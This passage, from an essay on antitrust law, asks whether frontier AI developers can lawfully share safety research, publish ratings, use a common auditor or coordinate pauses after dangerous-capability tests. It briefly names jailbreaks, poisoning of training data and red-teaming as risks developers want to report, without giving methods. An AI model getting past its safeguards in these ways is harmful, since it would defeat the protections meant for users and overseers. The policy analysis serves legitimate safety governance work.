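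The rules clause sets a minimum because the European Commission cleared a minimum standard for washing machines but fined the German carmakers for agreeing on a maximum. A shared release calendar or a cap on model capability would be risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives two less obvious examples. Developers might agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price, so that each could afford its safety research, and a court could still treat that as price-fixing. They might also agree that one will concentrate on business customers and another on consumers to avoid duplicating work, which would divide the market. A minimum standard does not address speed, however, since developers can all meet it and still race.

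Under the information clause, members can't examine one another's unreleased models. Felstead notes that such access could let a competitor infer commercially sensitive facts. But the access would be far more useful than what the charter allows. OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, so customers were already using the models in which they found any danger. The consortium could pay an outside laboratory to test models before release, but the laboratory would have to attract staff as good as the developers' own.

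Even the permitted exchanges have less official backing than they might seem to. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, told the antitrust agencies that their 2014 statement on computer attacks covers information such as hostile network addresses but does not adequately cover newer dangers that AI developers want to report. These include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and deliberate corruption of training data.

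Open admission answers the complaint that newspapers once made against the Associated Press, and that Singh makes against Project Glasswing. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the project would give more than 40 companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding security flaws, so that they could repair their software. Singh warns that Google could secure its browser while competitors waited, and that smaller security firms would fall behind CrowdStrike, a partner in the project. This complaint would be stronger against the consortium than against Anthropic, which could pick its own testers without a competitor's consent.

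If anyone can join, the consortium may describe an unrepaired flaw to a developer with poor security. It could show such flaws only to firms that pass a security check, as long as its founders had to pass the same check. Limiting developers to a third of the votes also has a drawback, because it gives the majority to people who know less about how the models work.

A consortium's charter cannot create active supervision, because only a legislature can give officials the power to reverse a private body's decisions. The consortium can make its work easy for officials to monitor and ask the Justice Department for clearance. Asking for clearance is safer than treating friendly remarks from officials as permission, but it takes time. If the department takes four months to issue a letter and developers release a major model every three months, each letter about a model's tests will arrive after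 a newer model has replaced it.

The technical record is harder to build than it was for doctors or dentists, because the developers want to prevent a disaster that has never happened. Without victims to point to, they need experiments that show what a model can do. Relying on experts' alarm instead would be risky. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, as possibly too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms did not follow its release. A plaintiff would certainly tell a jury about that. Yearly renewal guards against what happened to the American Medical Association, whose concern about chiropractors became unreasonable as the evidence changed. The staff have to publish enough evidence to persuade outsiders without teaching attackers how to misuse a model, and a standard may come too late if the experiments are slow.

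### Four designs through the legal test

The charter describes a fairly mild body, and the five developers could choose to do less or much more. The table shows four designs assessed by the steps a court would follow.

| Design | Agreement | Level of scrutiny | Harm to competition | Justification | Less restrictive alternative | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared research and incident reports | Yes | Rule of reason | Little, unless members learn one another's plans | Less duplicated work, faster repairs | Remove commercial details | Survives |
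| Published standards with public ratings | Yes, on the test | Rule of reason | A firm with an unfair rating loses sales | Buyers learn what they cannot check | Let outsiders do the scoring | Survives |
| Independent auditor under separate contracts | Yes, if each signs because the others do | Disputed | Customers wait longer for models | Weak, if a firm must stop over another firm's failure | Publish the results, or stop only the model that failed | Doubtful |
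| Formal coordinated pause | Yes, in writing | Probably per se | Firms with 90% of sales stop together | The court need not hear one | The court need not consider one | Condemned |

Developers can reduce the antitrust risk of shared research by registering it under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Felstead thinks the act would probably cover joint work on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and on tests of how well a model resists such attempts.

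Public ratings resemble the American Petroleum Institute's monogram, which survived because buyers could ignore it, but they become legally risky when buyers can't ignore them. Suppose the consortium grades developers on how well they monitor customers' use of a model. A sixth developer that lets customers download its model can't monitor them, so it fails however safe the model is. If a government then refuses to buy any model with a failing grade, the sixth developer can argue that its rivals wrote the test to exclude it, much as Indian Head did about plastic conduit. The consortium would do better to measure what a model can do than to prescribe how developers sell it.

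### Four ways to pause

The auditor and the formal pause come from a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. As Felstead describes it, evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, holds back similar models, and publishes no related research. Other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their own similar models. Everyone investigates the danger and adds safeguards, and work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett propose four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

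**Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. Felstead sees little antitrust risk here because nobody has agreed to anything. But a voluntary pause can easily become an agreement. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting would presumably need the other project's consent, and Felstead thinks the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to limit output.

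In a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract to hire an outside evaluator, notify one another of failures, and pause. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would condemn this per se as an output restriction.

**A mutual auditor.** Each developer signs its own contract with the same auditor, and promises to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Felstead calls the second promise a kind of coordinated output restraint, since one firm's failure cuts another firm's output. Using separate contracts wouldn't avoid this problem, because the Supreme Court found an agreement among the film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* even though each dealt separately with the same cinema manager. Felstead still thinks that an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers an arguable case for the rule of reason.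 Courts allow sports teams to agree on rules because a league couldn't exist without them, but the comparison with AI developers is weak because they already sell models without a common auditor.

The auditor design looks easier to defend if the developers drop the promise to stop when a rival's model fails. Each would then hold back only its own failed models, and the arrangement would work like the ladder makers' strength test. Alaga and Schuett justify the wider promise by arguing that similar models may share a dangerous ability. But an obvious less restrictive alternative is for the auditor to test the similar models and stop the ones that fail. Even the narrower version takes products off the market, so a plaintiff would still ask why publishing the results was not enough.

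If Congress or a regulator orders developers to pause when a model fails, a developer that obeys has not conspired with anyone, so Felstead sees no antitrust violation.

### Why an effective pause proves the agreement

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses an essay by Anthropic's in-house institute about AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thought a credible pause would need participation from well-resourced developers in several countries, a way for each to check that the others had stopped, and rules about what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

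A pause needs both inspectors and penalties, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a two-month pause costs each of the five developers $200 million if they all stop, while one that secretly keeps working gains $1 billion in new business. Each developer would then make $1.2 billion more by cheating than by stopping, and would know that the other four face the same temptation. If inspectors would catch half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $2.4 billion to make stopping more profitable, and without inspectors no penalty would be large enough.

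Commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection might make a pause work, but they also establish the existence and terms of an agreement among competitors. Felstead calls this the "real quagmire". A plaintiff could use the contract to show a "conscious commitment to a common scheme" and the penalty to show that the promise was serious. The inspections resemble the dress guild's audits, and each firm learns from notices of a failed test when its rivals will pause.

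The developers can leave out some of these parts, but then they are back to urging restraint. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking every developer to stop training its most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but Felstead notes that no developer paused. A company that announces the terms on which it would stop also takes some antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC obtained a consent decree from Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how a price war with its rival could end. Anthropic's essay was a general contribution to a public debate and much less specific than the Valassis executive's remarks.

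Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat a monitored pause more leniently because the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the developers' customers. But the Supreme Court allowed no exception for dangerous products in National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States. The much larger danger from AI might persuade a judge, but a company lawyer can't promise that it will.

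### A professional body

*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes binding the people who work for AI companies rather than the companies themselves. They would belong to a professional body, similar to the American Medical Association, with a code of ethics that forbids members to build unsafe AI. The paper argues that courts have sometimes applied the rule of reason to professional rules that they would otherwise have condemned per se. To qualify, a rule must come from a professional body, must not directly affect price or output, and must try to correct a market failure, such as clients' inability to judge the work. The paper claims only a "colorable argument" that the rule of reason would apply, and doesn't claim that the code would survive that review.

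Rule-of-reason review may not help the consortium much, since the engineers' society got it and still lost. A code against building unsafe models is easier to defend than the society's ban on competitive bidding because it doesn't protect anyone's fees. But if the code stopped all five developers from finishing their next models, a plaintiff would argue that it directly reduced output. The market-failure argument also fits imperfectly, because the fear is more that a model will hurt people who never used it than that clients will misjudge it.

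The association would also have trouble enforcing its rules. Doctors and lawyers need a licence to practise, but AI engineers don't, so a company can replace an employee who refuses to work on a model with someone who never joined the association. A licensing law would solve that problem, but if AI engineers controlled the licensing board, the state would have to supervise it actively for it to be immune from antitrust law. North Carolina failed to do this with its dental board.

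### A self-regulator created by Congress

Thomas proposes that Congress require every company above set levels of computing power, revenue or research spending to join the Frontier Model Forum. A new federal agency would supervise the Forum, much as the SEC supervises FINRA. Each member would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and members' fees would fund the system. If a new model scored above a danger threshold on a test of biological risk, it would have to pass further tests before release. The Forum could fine a developer that skipped these tests and suspend its model.

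This removes the central difficulty for the five developers, because they could openly have commitment, inspection and penalties. Thomas also expects the arrangement to keep up with the technology. Small changes, such as a new version of a test, would take effect at once, though the agency could suspend them. Larger changes would need public comment and approval within months.

The main objection is that the companies would capture their own regulator. Thomas replies that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a public process would be an improvement. Thomas also doubts that the rules would keep newcomers out, since a company that can spend billions on computing can afford to comply. This argument is persuasive about the cost of compliance, but a rule can exclude a competitor, such as the sixth developer with the downloadable model, without being expensive to follow.

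In 1994 researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide, although the dealers belonged to FINRA's predecessor, a self-regulator that the SEC supervised. The SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board, with seats for the public. Thomas offers this as a lesson for a new AI body, but it also shows that supervision can miss collusion for years. An AI body would have about a dozen members, each with far more political influence than a typical stockbroker. As Thomas says, so few firms would be easier to watch, but they could also coordinate with each other more easily.

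The Forum's power to suspend a model would probably face the constitutional objection that the Fifth Circuit upheld against the horse-racing authority, unless the agency had to approve each suspension first.

### Guidance or a review letter

The antitrust agencies could act without Congress. Felstead wants new guidelines to state when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. The old safe harbours wouldn't have helped much, since five firms with 90% of sales are far above the 20% market-share limit. The Competitive Enterprise Institute asked for a new one covering AI security and AI safety, and quoted former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott's list of what it should exclude, which includes "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation". A safe harbour with that exclusion would protect the consortium's research and incident reports but not a bare promise to pause.

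A business review letter would at least address a particular plan. Singh suggests that a review could limit what members exchange, how long they keep exclusive access to a model, and what they use it for. The department can answer that it has no present intention to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead suspects that developers haven't asked because they fear the department would decline to say, which would leave them no better informed and draw its attention.

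For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow the release of new capabilities for safety's sake. The Chamber reported that most opposed an exemption and saw value in guidance, though it kept the answers anonymous and gave no counts. One expert hoped the agencies would answer requests for letters promptly, and another wished for more confidence in the agencies.

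But guidance can't change the law that courts apply. One contributor pointed out that the engineers' case arguably forbids letting safety make up for lost competition, and that allowing it would lead people to seek the same treatment for every other social goal. The contributor still preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can easily withdraw guidance if it goes wrong. A developer planning a two-year research programme might be reluctant to rely on it for the same reason.

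### The dispute over an exemption

The Law Reform Institute has drafted an antitrust exemption modelled on the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. It would allow firms to exchange "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk, but the antitrust agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports the exemption. The idea also has some political support, since Gold reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

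The draft would protect conversations, but a promise to stop work probably doesn't count as "information or assistance". To cover pauses, Felstead would amend the research act to allow limits on output that respond to narrowly defined dangers through a transparent, temporary and reviewable process. That would spare the developers per se condemnation but might still leave them without a defence, because the act guarantees only the rule of reason, under which a court would again ask for a benefit to competition. Congress would also have to tell judges to count safety as a benefit.

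Hanley and Rao call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, and Law360 reports that the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere. Suppose five developers each spend $10 billion a year on training models and agree to cut that to $8 billion. Together they save $10 billion a year without any of them falling behind the others. An official who saw only the spending could not tell whether the agreement was a safety measure or a cartel. Developers could make their safety motive more credible by accepting terms that a cartel would dislike, such as an early expiry date and an outside body that decides when a pause starts.

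Other critics think an exemption is unnecessary. One contributor to the Chamber's discussion argued that a standard-setting organisation might be able to deal with safety under existing law, which is close to Miller's view. Felstead partly agrees, since he expects most joint testing and incident sharing to survive a challenge, but he worries that cautious lawyers will forbid it anyway. So for shared research and public ratings, the disagreement is mostly about how much reassurance companies need. For a formal pause, existing law is adequate only if the law ought to forbid one. Some of the Chamber's contributors clearly think it should, and one would have the government regulate AI in advance instead.

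### A legal duty to stop

A statute that ordered each developer to stop at set danger thresholds would avoid the antitrust problem, because the consortium's members wouldn't need to promise one another anything and the government would inspect developers and punish violations. The members could lobby for the law together without an antitrust exemption, as the railroads did when they sought laws against the truckers.

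Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. If Congress writes the thresholds into the statute, they may be out of date within a year. If an agency sets them, it will need much of the developers' private information and some of their staff, which brings back the risk of capture that Thomas's critics raise. The consortium could help modestly by developing tests that the agency would be free to adopt or reject.

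### What federal clearance leaves open

A review letter or new guidelines might not bind the next administration and would not stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, like those in *Buist v. Anthropic*, from suing. A federal statute can bar suits by all of these parties if it also covers state antitrust law. Felstead also suggests further work on section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

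None of this binds a foreign enforcer. The European Commission could investigate a pause that delayed models for European customers. Europe's exemption for beneficial agreements allows more room for safety than American law, but it requires that some real competition remain, which would be hard to show if developers with 90% of sales had stopped together. Felstead mentions that the European Union has standing exemptions for some joint research, and that Australia's competition authority can exempt whole classes of conduct. The five developers would have to satisfy each authority separately. Anthropic's own conditions call for developers in several countries to stop together, so more governments would have to allow a more complete pause.
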